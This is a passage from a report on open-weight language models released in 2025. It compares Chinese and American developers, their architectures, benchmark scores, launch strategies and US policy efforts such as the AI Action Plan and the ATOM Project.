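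Z.ai released GLM-4.6 on 30 September, again under the MIT license and at the same size as GLM-4.5. According to a launch notice on Barchart, the update extended the context window from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens and made the model better at programming. Cerebras, an American chip company, soon published a version cut down to 218 billion parameters.

### October to December: reasoning between tool calls

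Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, released Ling-1T on 9 October under the MIT licence. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which roughly 50 billion are active. Ant aimed for short answers, and reported 70.4 per cent on AIME 2025 with about 4,000 tokens per problem. The reasoning models that led the open field that autumn scored much higher but used far more tokens. DeepSeek later listed K2 Thinking at 94.5 per cent with 24,000 tokens in a comparison of models.

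MiniMax, from Shanghai, first came near the top of the open leaderboards with M2. Caixin's *MiniMax Unveils M2 Model to Compete on Speed and Cost* (2025) dates the launch to 27 October. Interconnects later gave the date as 3 November, which must be wrong because Caixin's article appeared on 28 October. M2 has 230 billion parameters, of which MiniMax says only 10 billion are active, so each token takes less than a third of the computation it takes in K2. MiniMax also dropped the linear attention of its earlier models and returned to standard attention in every layer.

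The model's other distinctive feature was interleaved thinking, in which a model reasons again after each tool call instead of planning everything at the start. This lets it change its plan when a search returns something unexpected or a program fails. Anthropic's Claude models were the best-known models with this feature.

DeepSeek later published a score of 69.4 per cent for M2 on SWE-bench Verified. DeepLearning.AI's *Open-Weights Coding Leader* reported that M2 ranked first among open models on Artificial Analysis's independent index and had an MIT licence. Lambert and Brand considered M2 a real leap for a company whose earlier models had usually performed worse than claimed.

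Moonshot followed on 6 November with K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2 with the same size and licence. The company wrote in *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* that the model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss could already do something similar.

Moonshot also reduced the model's storage size by rounding the experts' weights to 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. It did this during the later part of training, so the model could learn to work around the rounding errors. Rounding after training often hurts reasoning models because they write long answers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that the download shrank from 1.03 terabytes to 594 gigabytes. The weights therefore fit on eight processors with 80 gigabytes each, while the original K2 needed 13. One developer ran the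 model on two high-end Apple desktop computers at about 15 tokens per second.

In Moonshot's own tests K2 Thinking led on two benchmarks for search and reasoning with tools, and trailed on fixing software:

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert-level questions) | 44.9 | 41.7 | 32.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 60.2 | 54.9 | 24.1 |
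| SWE-bench Verified | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.2 |

Test conditions have a large effect on such comparisons. OpenAI published a score of 35.2 for GPT-5 on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam. Moonshot measured 41.7 for GPT-5 on only the questions without images, which made the comparison fairer and Moonshot's own lead smaller. Moonshot also blocked access to Hugging Face, where a model might find the answers. Without the block, K2 Thinking scored 51.3.

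K2 Thinking also did well in independent tests. Artificial Analysis measured its score on the telecoms part of τ²-bench at 93 per cent, the highest it had recorded. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Artificial Analysis put the model one point behind GPT-5 on its overall index. K2 Thinking used more tokens than any other model on that index, but running the tests cost $380, against $817 for Claude Sonnet and at least $829 for GPT-5.

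People who downloaded K2 Thinking's weights or rented the model from another company did not necessarily get the same performance as users of Moonshot's own service. Lambert and Brand reported that outside hosts struggled to run the model correctly, and that results on one agent test differed greatly between Moonshot's service and a third party's. Moonshot published its own measurements of how often different hosts produced valid tool calls, and many of the hosts did poorly.

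DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December under the MIT licence, at the same size as V3.1. The main change is that V3.2 attends to only the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens instead of all of them. In a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6 per cent of the tokens. DeepSeek had tested this change in an experimental version in September.

To find them, V3.2 uses a small extra component that DeepSeek calls a lightning indexer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the relevance of an earlier token *s* to the current token *t* as I(t,s) = Σ w · max(0, q · k). Here q is a short query vector for the current token, k is a short key vector for the earlier one, w is a weight, and the sum runs over a few indexer heads. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its work grows with the square of the text's length, but each comparison takes much less computation than in full attention.

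DeepSeek added this to its existing V3.1 model. It first froze the network and trained only the indexer, for 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens ordinary attention would weight most. It then limited attention to the tokens the indexer selected and trained the whole network on another 944 billion tokens. The experimental version scored about the same as V3.1 on DeepSeek's benchmarks, and the two were also close on Arena in November. On Artificial Analysis's independent test of long documents, the experimental version was four points ahead. The saving therefore seems to have caused little loss of quality.

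DeepSeek's later training was much like Z.ai's. It trained specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and search, used them to generate examples for one combined model, and finished with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek spent more than 10 per cent as much on these later stages as on the initial training. R1's extra training had cost about 5 per cent as much as training V3.

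DeepSeek spent some of the money on agent tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip that meets a dozen conditions. Software agents generated 4,417 of these tasks, along with programs to check the answers. On a sample of 50, the experimental version of V3.2 solved 12 per cent and the best closed model solved 62 per cent. V3.2 also keeps its reasoning from one tool call to the next, whereas R1 discarded its reasoning whenever a new message arrived and had to work through the problem again.

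DeepSeek compared V3.2 with the other open models that reasoned while using tools:

| Test | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | MiniMax-M2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1 | 94.5 | 78.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 25.1 | 23.9 | 12.5 | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.1 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
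| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.4 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 35.2 | 54.2 |
| Tool-Decathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 35.2 | 17.6 | 16.0 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

The comparison slightly favors V3.2, because its 46.4 on Terminal-Bench came from running it inside Anthropic's Claude Code. With Terminus, a different agent program, and without reasoning, it scored 39.3. Several of K2 Thinking's scores match those Moonshot published, so DeepSeek probably copied them. Even so, MiniMax-M2 was well behind the other two open models on mathematics and expert questions, despite its high place on the index in October.

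DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, with fewer limits on the length of its reasoning. The variant reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. It almost equalled Gemini 3 Pro on programming contests, but used 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000.

DeepSeek was less optimistic about open models than much of the press. Its researchers wrote that "the performance gap between closed-source and open-source models appears to be widening", and blamed inefficient attention, too few resources for post-training and weak performance as agents. They had an interest in presenting V3.2 as the remedy for all three. Still, a leading Chinese developer was saying that open models were falling behind, a month before The Decoder wrote of a dozen developers matching global competition.

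Xiaomi released the last of these models, MiMo-V2-Flash, on 16 December under the MIT licence. It has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. In five of every six layers, attention covers only the latest 128 tokens. Xiaomi used specialist teacher models too, but they scored the student model's own answers token by token instead of supplying examples to copy. Xiaomi reported a score of 73.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above DeepSeek's figure for V3.2.

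### A shared way of launching models

The companies also came to launch their models in much the same way. In November Lambert and Brand described a Chinese "playbook" with four steps:

1. The company builds a following on social media, mainly Twitter, where its researchers post as well as its official accounts.
2. It arranges for Western partners to support the model from the first day. These include vLLM, a program for running models, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to them, and coding tools such as Cline. It often offers free API access for a limited time.
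3. It sells a coding subscription that works with Claude Code, at a lower price than Anthropic's.
4. It develops its own tools and trains the next model to work better with them.

When MiniMax launched M2, it offered free access for a limited time, advertised a price of 8 per cent of Claude Sonnet's and listed Claude Code, Cursor and Cline among the tools that worked with the model. Moonshot had used parts of this approach in July. Its launch post, *Kimi K2*, offered free use in the company's chatbot and an API compatible with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so programmers could try K2 in existing software by changing little more than the address and the access key.

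Anyone may host open weights, so the developer has to compete for paying customers with other companies selling the same model. A cheap subscription, tools that fit the model, and other hosts' mistakes all give people a reason to buy from the developer. Lambert and Brand thought the strategy was working, and cited reports that Z.ai had more than 100,000 API users outside China.

Chinese labs also benefited from releasing models soon after training, while Anthropic sometimes holds a model for months. Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* put the raw performance gap between the best closed and open models at four to six months or more, but the faster releases made the gap between models people could use look smaller.

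### Reaching the open frontier in six months

Interconnects also wrote that some Chinese labs with top benchmark scores had begun work on foundation models only after R1 came out, and that many companies took six months to get roughly level with the open frontier. It didn't name those labs. Z.ai was not one of them, since it had been training language models for years. Meituan's timing is a closer match, since it released LongCat-Flash a little over seven months after R1.

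Meituan's technical report suggests how such speed was possible. The main training run covered more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, on tens of thousands of processors. Meituan could take compressed attention and much of its method for balancing experts from DeepSeek's publications. DeepSeek had also published how it trained its reasoning model, R1, so any newcomer could read the method. Meituan's engineers found good training settings on small models and transferred them to the large one. They also started with a trained model half the size and expanded it, which worked better than starting from random weights.

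A company with enough money, engineers and processors could therefore skip much of the trial and error that DeepSeek had gone through, though newcomers without tens of thousands of processors could hardly have done the same. Meituan also fell behind again after catching up. By mid-December, K2 Thinking and V3.2 had advanced the open frontier, and Brand and Lambert placed Meituan two tiers below the developers of those models.

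The table gives each developer's main open text model as of mid-December 2025, including three from June that their makers had not replaced. The choice for Alibaba is debatable because Qwen3-Coder is larger, though more specialised. Z.ai and MiniMax released further updates, GLM-4.7 and M2.1, in the last ten days of the year.

| Developer | Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Licence | Date in 2025 |
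| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 / 37 | MIT | 1 December |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | about 1,000 / 32 | Modified MIT | 6 November |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B, July versions | 235 / 22 | Apache 2.0 | July |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | 355 / 32 | MIT | 30 September |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | 230 / 10 | MIT | 27 October |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash | 560 / about 27 | MIT | 1 September |
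| Ant Group | Ling-1T | about 1,000 / about 50 | MIT | 9 October |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash | 309 / 15 | MIT | 16 December |
| StepFun | Step3 | 321 / 38 | Apache 2.0 | 31 July |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B | 36 / 36 | Apache 2.0 | 20 August |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | 300 / 47 | Apache 2.0 | 30 June |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-A13B | 80 / 13 | Tencent's own | 27 June |
| Xiaohongshu | dots.llm1 | 142 / 14 | MIT | 6 June |

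## American open-weight developers in 2025

On 23 November 2025, Lambert and Brand listed the American organisations that they thought were building serious open models. They counted 13 active ones:

- **Established companies:** Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and the business-software firm ServiceNow.
- **Start-ups:** Arcee (in one entry with its partners Datology and Prime Intellect), Hugging Face, Liquid AI, Moondream and Reflection.
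- **Research institutions:** the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit known as Ai2, and Stanford University.

Reflection had raised about $2 billion to build open models but had released none, so only 12 developers had models to download. Lambert and Brand listed three more companies, Meta, Reka and xAI, as "unclear" because they had contributed in the past but were now doing less. xAI kept promising to release its old Grok models, but Lambert and Brand had yet to see anything useful result from this.

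Lambert and Brand called the American total comparable to China's, which they put at about 20. That estimate is a little high, but both countries clearly had a dozen or so developers. Lambert and Brand thought the main difference was that many American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. The table lists the main American text models of the year.

| Developer | Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Licence | Date in 2025 |
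| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 14 / 14 | MIT | January |
| Google | Gemma 3 | 27 / 27 | Google's own | March |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 / 17 | Meta's own | 5 April |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 117 / 5.1 | Apache 2.0 | 5 August |
| IBM | Granite 4.0 H-Small | 32 / 9 | Apache 2.0 | October |
| Arcee | Trinity Mini | 26 / 3 | Apache 2.0 | 1 December |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 32 / 32 | Apache 2.0 | 12 December |
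| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Nano | 32 / 3.2 | Nvidia's own | December |

By mid-December, ten of 13 Chinese developers had a main open model with more than 200 billion parameters. Of these eight American developers, only Meta did, and its commitment to open weights was in doubt. The gap in licences was narrower. Five of the eight American models came under MIT or Apache 2.0, but the largest, Meta's, had one of the most restrictive licences.

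### Llama 4

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). With Llama 3, Meta had only wanted to make open models competitive with closed ones. On 5 April Meta announced its first mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick (*The Llama 4 herd*, 2025). Scout has 109 billion total parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, with 17 billion active in each.

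Meta trained Maverick partly by distillation from Behemoth, a model of nearly two trillion parameters that was itself still in training. A language model normally learns from the token that comes next in a text. Maverick also learned from the probabilities that Behemoth assigned to the possible next tokens, and Meta changed how much each counted as training went on.

Meta said Maverick was comparable to the latest DeepSeek V3 on reasoning and coding, with less than half the active parameters. This result was less impressive than it would have been a few months earlier, because DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, had been out for almost 11 weeks and Meta released no reasoning model to compete with it.

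Meta also advertised an Arena score of 1417, which belonged to an "experimental chat version" rather than the model people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. They added the public version to the leaderboard, and Neowin reported that it ranked below rivals that were months old. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its benchmark scores.

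Meta advertised a context of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout but trained the model on contexts of at most 256,000, relying on the design of its attention layers to handle inputs about 40 times longer. Independent testers found that the Llama 4 models did reasonably well on standard tests but struggled with long texts, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

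Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use its Llama 4 models, as ActuIA's *Meta dominates multimodal AI with initial releases of Llama 4* noted. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* complained that such rules handicap American companies, because Chinese companies can ignore them, and that European companies got no licence. Tencent's licence has a similar exclusion for Europe.

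Meta never released Behemoth. Lockwood's *Llama 4* attributes this to poor performance, although Meta had reported that the model beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Llama 4* that the release "feels entirely lost" and that Meta had taken too long over it. By November, he and Brand had heard nothing more from Meta about open models.

### Open models from OpenAI and Google

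OpenAI's gpt-oss models were its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models that reason before answering and accept only text. The larger model activates four of 128 experts in each layer, and training it took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and needed just over a tenth as many GPU-hours.

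OpenAI stored the experts' weights in a format that takes 4.25 bits per parameter. Each weight is a 4-bit number, and each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which adds 0.25 bits per weight. As a result, the 117-billion-parameter model fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model runs on machines with 16 gigabytes. K2 Thinking, which Moonshot compressed in a similar way three months later, needs eight of the 80-gigabyte processors.

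Users can set gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. In OpenAI's tests, its score on AIME 2025 rose from 50.4 per cent at low effort to 80.0 at medium and 92.5 at high. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 47.9, 52.6 and 62.4 per cent. The high-effort score is slightly below those Moonshot and Z.ai had reported in July for models with several times as many parameters.

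The gpt-oss models are much weaker at recalling facts than at reasoning. In *The best Chinese open-weight models*, Williams (2025) reported that gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 16.8 per cent of the factual questions in the SimpleQA test, compared with about 50 per cent for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1. When gpt-oss-120b lacked an answer, it almost always made one up. Williams still considered it almost certainly the most capable American open model, and in December it was the only American entry in the Stanford brief's list of 25.

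An independent British evaluation, *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), was less favorable. It compared the two models with six other open models on ten benchmarks and ranked them in the middle overall. They were good at code but weak in languages other than English. The small model often beat the large one, including on MMLU, where OpenAI had reported 85.3 for the small model and 90.0 for the large. This may have more to do with how the models were set up than with the models themselves, because they expect a special conversation format, and Lambert and Brand found that outside hosts had trouble running them correctly.

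Releasing an open model also raised a safety concern for OpenAI, because it can't withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model nearly matched the fine-tuned version without such tuning.

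Google's Gemma 3 is a family of small dense models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Brand and Lambert wrote that people valued it for its command of many languages and its ability to interpret images, which few Western open models could do well. It does not reason at length, so Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B is a fairer comparison than the Qwen3 models. In Ai2's tests, Gemma led on AIME 2025 by 22.9 to 13.4, while Qwen led on MMLU by 84.6 to 74.6.

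### Nvidia and Ai2 publish their data

Nvidia had been releasing Nemotron models for some time, and Lambert and Brand called it arguably the American leader in open models after Llama 4. They judged that its nine-billion-parameter Nemotron 2 model matched or beat Chinese models of that size. In December, Nvidia released *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) with its training code, recipe and most of its data.

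Only six of the model's 52 layers use standard attention. Many of the others use Mamba, a design that processes long texts with less computation, much like the linear attention in MiniMax's early models. The model accepts up to a million tokens. In Nvidia's tests on one H200 processor, with 8,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output, it ran 3.3 times as fast as a Qwen3 model of similar size and 2.2 times as fast as gpt-oss-20b.

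| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.1 | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.3 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-bench, with the OpenHands agent program | 38.8 | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 35.9 | 59.0 | 34.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge in many languages) | 59.5 | 77.6 | 69.1 |

NVIDIA's own figures contradict its claim that its model surpassed both others in all categories. The model was behind on languages and, compared with Qwen, far behind on one of the two long-text tests. The test set-up also made a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI had reported 60.7 for gpt-oss-20b with its own tools, while NVIDIA listed 34.0.

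Nvidia's published recipe includes many small efficiency gains that other developers can copy. In one training stage, the model wrote 16 answers to each request and a second model judged them in pairs. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so Nvidia's researchers arranged the answers in a ring and compared each with the next, which takes only 16. They also gave a small bonus to the answers with shorter reasoning in each group, which cut the length of the model's output by 30 per cent without losing accuracy.

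Ai2 went further than Nvidia by releasing the data, code and training logs for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Ai2 trained the larger model on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on selected mathematics, code and question-answering data, and finally on long documents. It then turned this into a reasoning model using supervised examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

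All this took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU per hour (56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2). Ettinger and colleagues counted all the time the cluster was in use, including crashes and evaluations, so their figure is more realistic than DeepSeek's for V3. Both figures leave out earlier research, and Olmo 3's also leaves out the further reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 in December.

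Ai2 tested Olmo 3.1 Think against Alibaba's Qwen3 32B on 16 benchmarks, and Olmo scored higher on seven. It led on AIME 2025 (78.1 to 70.9) and trailed on GPQA's graduate-level science questions (57.5 to 67.3). Ai2 used about a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba.

Independent results are much less favorable. Williams listed Intelligence Index scores of 36 for the original Olmo 3 32B Think, 52 for a Qwen3 model of the same size and 43 for a Qwen3 model with only four billion parameters. Olmo 3.1 did not yet have a score, but it would have had to gain 16 points over the original to match the Qwen3 model of its size. Olmo's lead over other fully open models looks more secure. On AIME 2025, Olmo 3.1 beat K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters from the LLM360 project, by 78.1 to 70.3. Ai2's previous 32-billion-parameter model, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), had scored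 0.9, though it had no training in long reasoning.

### Smaller releases

The largest of IBM's Granite 4 models has 32 billion parameters, and most of the family combines Mamba with attention, as Nvidia's models do. Brand and Lambert thought IBM's releases were consistently good and underrated, and were pleased that the company was moving to larger sizes. Microsoft's Phi-4 began as a 14-billion-parameter model, and the company then added smaller reasoning versions such as Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning. Brand and Lambert called the Phi models solid and easy to overlook.

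Arcee was newer to training its own models, and unlike Microsoft or Google, it had committed fully to open ones. Its Trinity Mini was small, but Lambert and Brand said Arcee was one of the four developers they were watching most closely, along with Ai2, Nvidia and Reflection.

### Why so few American models were large

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could train the largest models, but they sold access to their best ones through apps and APIs. Publishing the weights would have let any hosting company sell the same thing. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, published in July, Lambert attributed much of the shortage of American open models to their lack of business value.

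Chinese start-ups faced the same problem with hosts but had more to gain from releasing open weights. Zixuan Li of Z.ai said in an interview quoted by Williams that a Chinese company needs to be open because some customers won't try its models through its API. Open weights let those customers test a model without sending data to China. Li estimated that Z.ai received only 5 to 10 per cent of the business in services built on its GLM models, which was enough for the company at the time. OpenAI and Google already had customers who trusted their services, so giving up most of that business would have made little sense.

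Other American developers had reasons to stay small. Ai2 had roughly a thousand processors for Olmo 3, whereas Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on tens of thousands. Liquid AI and Hugging Face were building models for phones and laptops, where a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is too large to be useful. Nvidia, by contrast, announced two larger Nemotron 3 models, Super and Ultra, for the following months (NVIDIA, 2025).

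### A different specialisation, or a weakness?

One can read the American releases as a sensible division of labor. Most businesses and researchers can't run a trillion-parameter model, and many tasks don't need one. Brand and Lambert argued that dense models of 7 and 32 billion parameters had become scarce since Llama's decline, partly because Alibaba withheld the base versions of some Qwen models. People adapting a model to their own work usually prefer to start from a base version.

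Full release of data and code also allows research that open weights alone do not. Ettinger and colleagues gave an example from reinforcement learning. Researchers had found that some models improved on a benchmark even when the rewards were spurious. If the benchmark's questions were already in the training data, reinforcement learning may have brought out remembered answers, and the result would not show that the quality of the reward hardly matters. Outsiders cannot check this for a model whose data are secret. Ai2 therefore published a set of reinforcement-learning problems after removing any overlap with Olmo's earlier training data.

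Companies can also benefit from access to earlier checkpoints. Hanna Hajishirzi, one of Olmo's leaders, told Williams that many people conclude fine-tuning doesn't work because they have only the final version of a model to train. If a model has been heavily trained on code, for example, a company that wants it to comment on essays may do better fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint.

The argument is much weaker on size, because the United States was not alone in making good small models. Alibaba had good models at almost every size up to 235 billion parameters, and Williams quoted Lambert's remark that Qwen alone roughly matched the entire American open field. Even Nvidia's open releases relied partly on Alibaba. Nvidia's researchers used Qwen3 models to rephrase web pages, translate documents and rewrite code for the training data, and the model that compared answers in pairs was a retrained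 Qwen3.

The lack of large American models also limited organisations that could not use Chinese ones. Williams spoke to several people whose organisations ruled out Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. If they wanted to run a model themselves, they had to settle for gpt-oss or something weaker. Some American developers, mostly Ai2, Stanford, Hugging Face and Nvidia, specialised in documented training, but this did not help a company that needed the strongest model it could host.

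### The AI Action Plan and the ATOM Project

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains a short passage on open models. The White House argued that start-ups need models that don't tie them to one supplier, that businesses and governments have data too sensitive to send to outside vendors, and that academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. It also saw "geostrategic value" in open models, since they could become standards around the world, and wanted the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values". Developers would still decide whether to release their models.

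The passage recommends five actions:

1. Develop a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can buy it without long contracts.
2. Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme.
3. Prepare that pilot to become a lasting operation.
4. Publish a new national strategy for AI research.
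5. Bring interested groups together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support as unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. Lambert welcomed the passage but pointed out that the research programme gives many people small amounts of computing power, too little for anyone to train a leading model. None of the five actions would pay for such a model.

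Lambert had already called for an "American DeepSeek", and on 4 August he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) to campaign for one. He works at Ai2, which would be an obvious candidate for any new money, though he described the project as a community movement and not a fundraising effort. The project's supporters included OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, according to It's FOSS's *Can America Catch Up?*.

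Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* argues that longer-term advances depend on a wider research community, because closed companies can pursue only a few ideas and concentrate on their next model. That community needs open models to experiment on and uses the strongest available, which were increasingly Chinese. Much of the research on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, for instance, used Qwen. Lambert expected American researchers and businesses to keep shifting towards foreign models unless the United States built better ones.

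He recommended at least one American laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading processors. He thought that matching the leaders would take a mixture-of-experts model of 200 to 600 billion parameters or more, and that splitting the processors among many small projects would not produce one. In a Washington Post article excerpted by Slashdot, he said that many processors would cost $100 million or more.

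DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 processors. Lambert justified the larger figure of 10,000 on the grounds that a laboratory also needs processors for experiments during the main run. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. That would take about nine days on 10,000 H100s and 85 days on the cluster that Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

Lambert also wrote that at least five Chinese laboratories were level with or ahead of the best American open model, and compared Meta to a lone runner against a team of five. He did not list the five, but he named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Tencent. The comparison went out of date the next day, when OpenAI released gpt-oss. Tencent was the doubtful case, since its Hunyuan-A13B had scored 87.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 95.8 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's model also had well under 200 billion parameters,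 which suggests that Lambert set his minimum size too high, at least for reasoning tasks. A later version of the text on The ATOM Project's website keeps the claim about five laboratories but calls for "multiple labs" in the United States instead of at least one.

Williams reported that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia had given Ai2 $150 million to build open models for scientists, a grant Nvidia linked to the Action Plan. That is more than Lambert's minimum for the processors, but it also has to pay for the work of building the models. The campaign for American open models continued into 2026. That August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter urging the United States to lead in open-weight AI, whose signatories included Amazon, AMD and Arcee.

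## December 2025: how many Chinese developers pass each test of competitiveness

In December 2025, between two and five Chinese developers, depending on the test, had an open-weight model that outscored the best American open-weight model. More than a dozen were releasing open models, but far fewer were at the frontier on any measure of performance.

Four of the tests below use OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the threshold because it was the highest-scoring American open model on all three scoreboards. By definition, then, one American developer, OpenAI, passes those tests. The tier rows come from Brand and Lambert's ranking of 14 December, the Arena rows from Meinhardt and colleagues' table of 4 December, and the Capabilities Index rows from Epoch AI. The Intelligence Index has two rows because the scores in the Stanford brief differ from those Williams listed on 15 December.

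| Test | Chinese developers that pass | American developers that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere on the December tier list | 18 | 13 |
| Top three of its six tiers | 9: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, StepFun, Ant Group, Meituan, Tencent | 3: Google, IBM, Nvidia |
| Top two tiers | 5: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax | 0 |
| Open model at or above gpt-oss-120b on Arena | 5: Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meituan | 1: OpenAI |
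| The same on the Capabilities Index | 3: Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek | 1: OpenAI |
| The same on the Intelligence Index, brief's scores | 2: Moonshot AI, Alibaba | 1: OpenAI |
| The same on the Intelligence Index, 15 December | 2 or 3: Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, probably MiniMax | 1: OpenAI |
| Open model tied for first place on Arena | 2: Z.ai, Moonshot AI | 0 |
| Open model level with the best closed models on the Capabilities Index | 0 | 0 |

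### Five developers on Arena

The brief's table of the 25 highest-scoring open models on Arena has 23 Chinese entries, one French and one American. The American model, from OpenAI, ranks 24th, below 22 Chinese models. Those 22 come from only five developers: Alibaba has eight, DeepSeek seven, Moonshot AI and Z.ai three each, and Meituan one. Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax, StepFun, ByteDance, Ant Group and Xiaomi have no models in the table.

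The next table gives each developer's highest score on each measure among its open models, so one row can combine scores from several models.

| Developer | Arena | Arena, coding | Intelligence Index, brief | Intelligence Index, 15 December | Capabilities Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | 1442 | 1458 | 56 | 56 | no score |
| Moonshot AI | 1438 | 1450 | 66 | 67 | 145.1 |
| Alibaba | 1427 | 1457 | 62 | 57 | 145.3 |
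| DeepSeek | 1426 | 1438 | 58 | 66 | 144.7 |
| Meituan | 1420 | 1460 | 49 | not listed | not listed |
| OpenAI | 1368 | 1398 | 59 | 61 | 139.6 |

Z.ai's 74-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer GLM-4.6 about 60 per cent of the time. Meituan's 52-point lead implies 57 per cent. These preferences are clear but modest, and some of the 22 releases barely lead. The original R1 is five points ahead of gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba's first Qwen3 flagship is one point ahead. Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings*, a copy of Arena's ranking from February 2026, lists margins of error of three to nine points for Chinese models of this generation, so leads this small are weak evidence of a real preference.

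The order of the leading Chinese developers is just as uncertain. OpenLM, a separate site, calculated the scores in the brief from Arena's votes. In Cherry Studio's copy of Arena's own scores, four developers were effectively level, with K2 Thinking at 1429, GLM-4.6 at 1425, DeepSeek's experimental V3.2 at 1423 and the July Qwen3 at 1422. The finished V3.2, which came too late for the brief, scored 1421, so leaving it out did not put DeepSeek at a disadvantage.

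The same five developers rank ahead of OpenAI in the brief's coding column, but Meituan moves from last to first among them. Only three points separate Meituan, Z.ai and Alibaba, however, and a copy of Arena's coding scores from early December, published by AITNT News (2025), gives margins of error of about 7 to 15 points for Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models. Although Alibaba built Qwen3-Coder for programming, it scored 51 points lower on coding than the company's best general models, probably because Arena's voters judge single answers, while Alibaba designed Qwen3-Coder for long tasks with tools.

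### Closed models behind the Arena results

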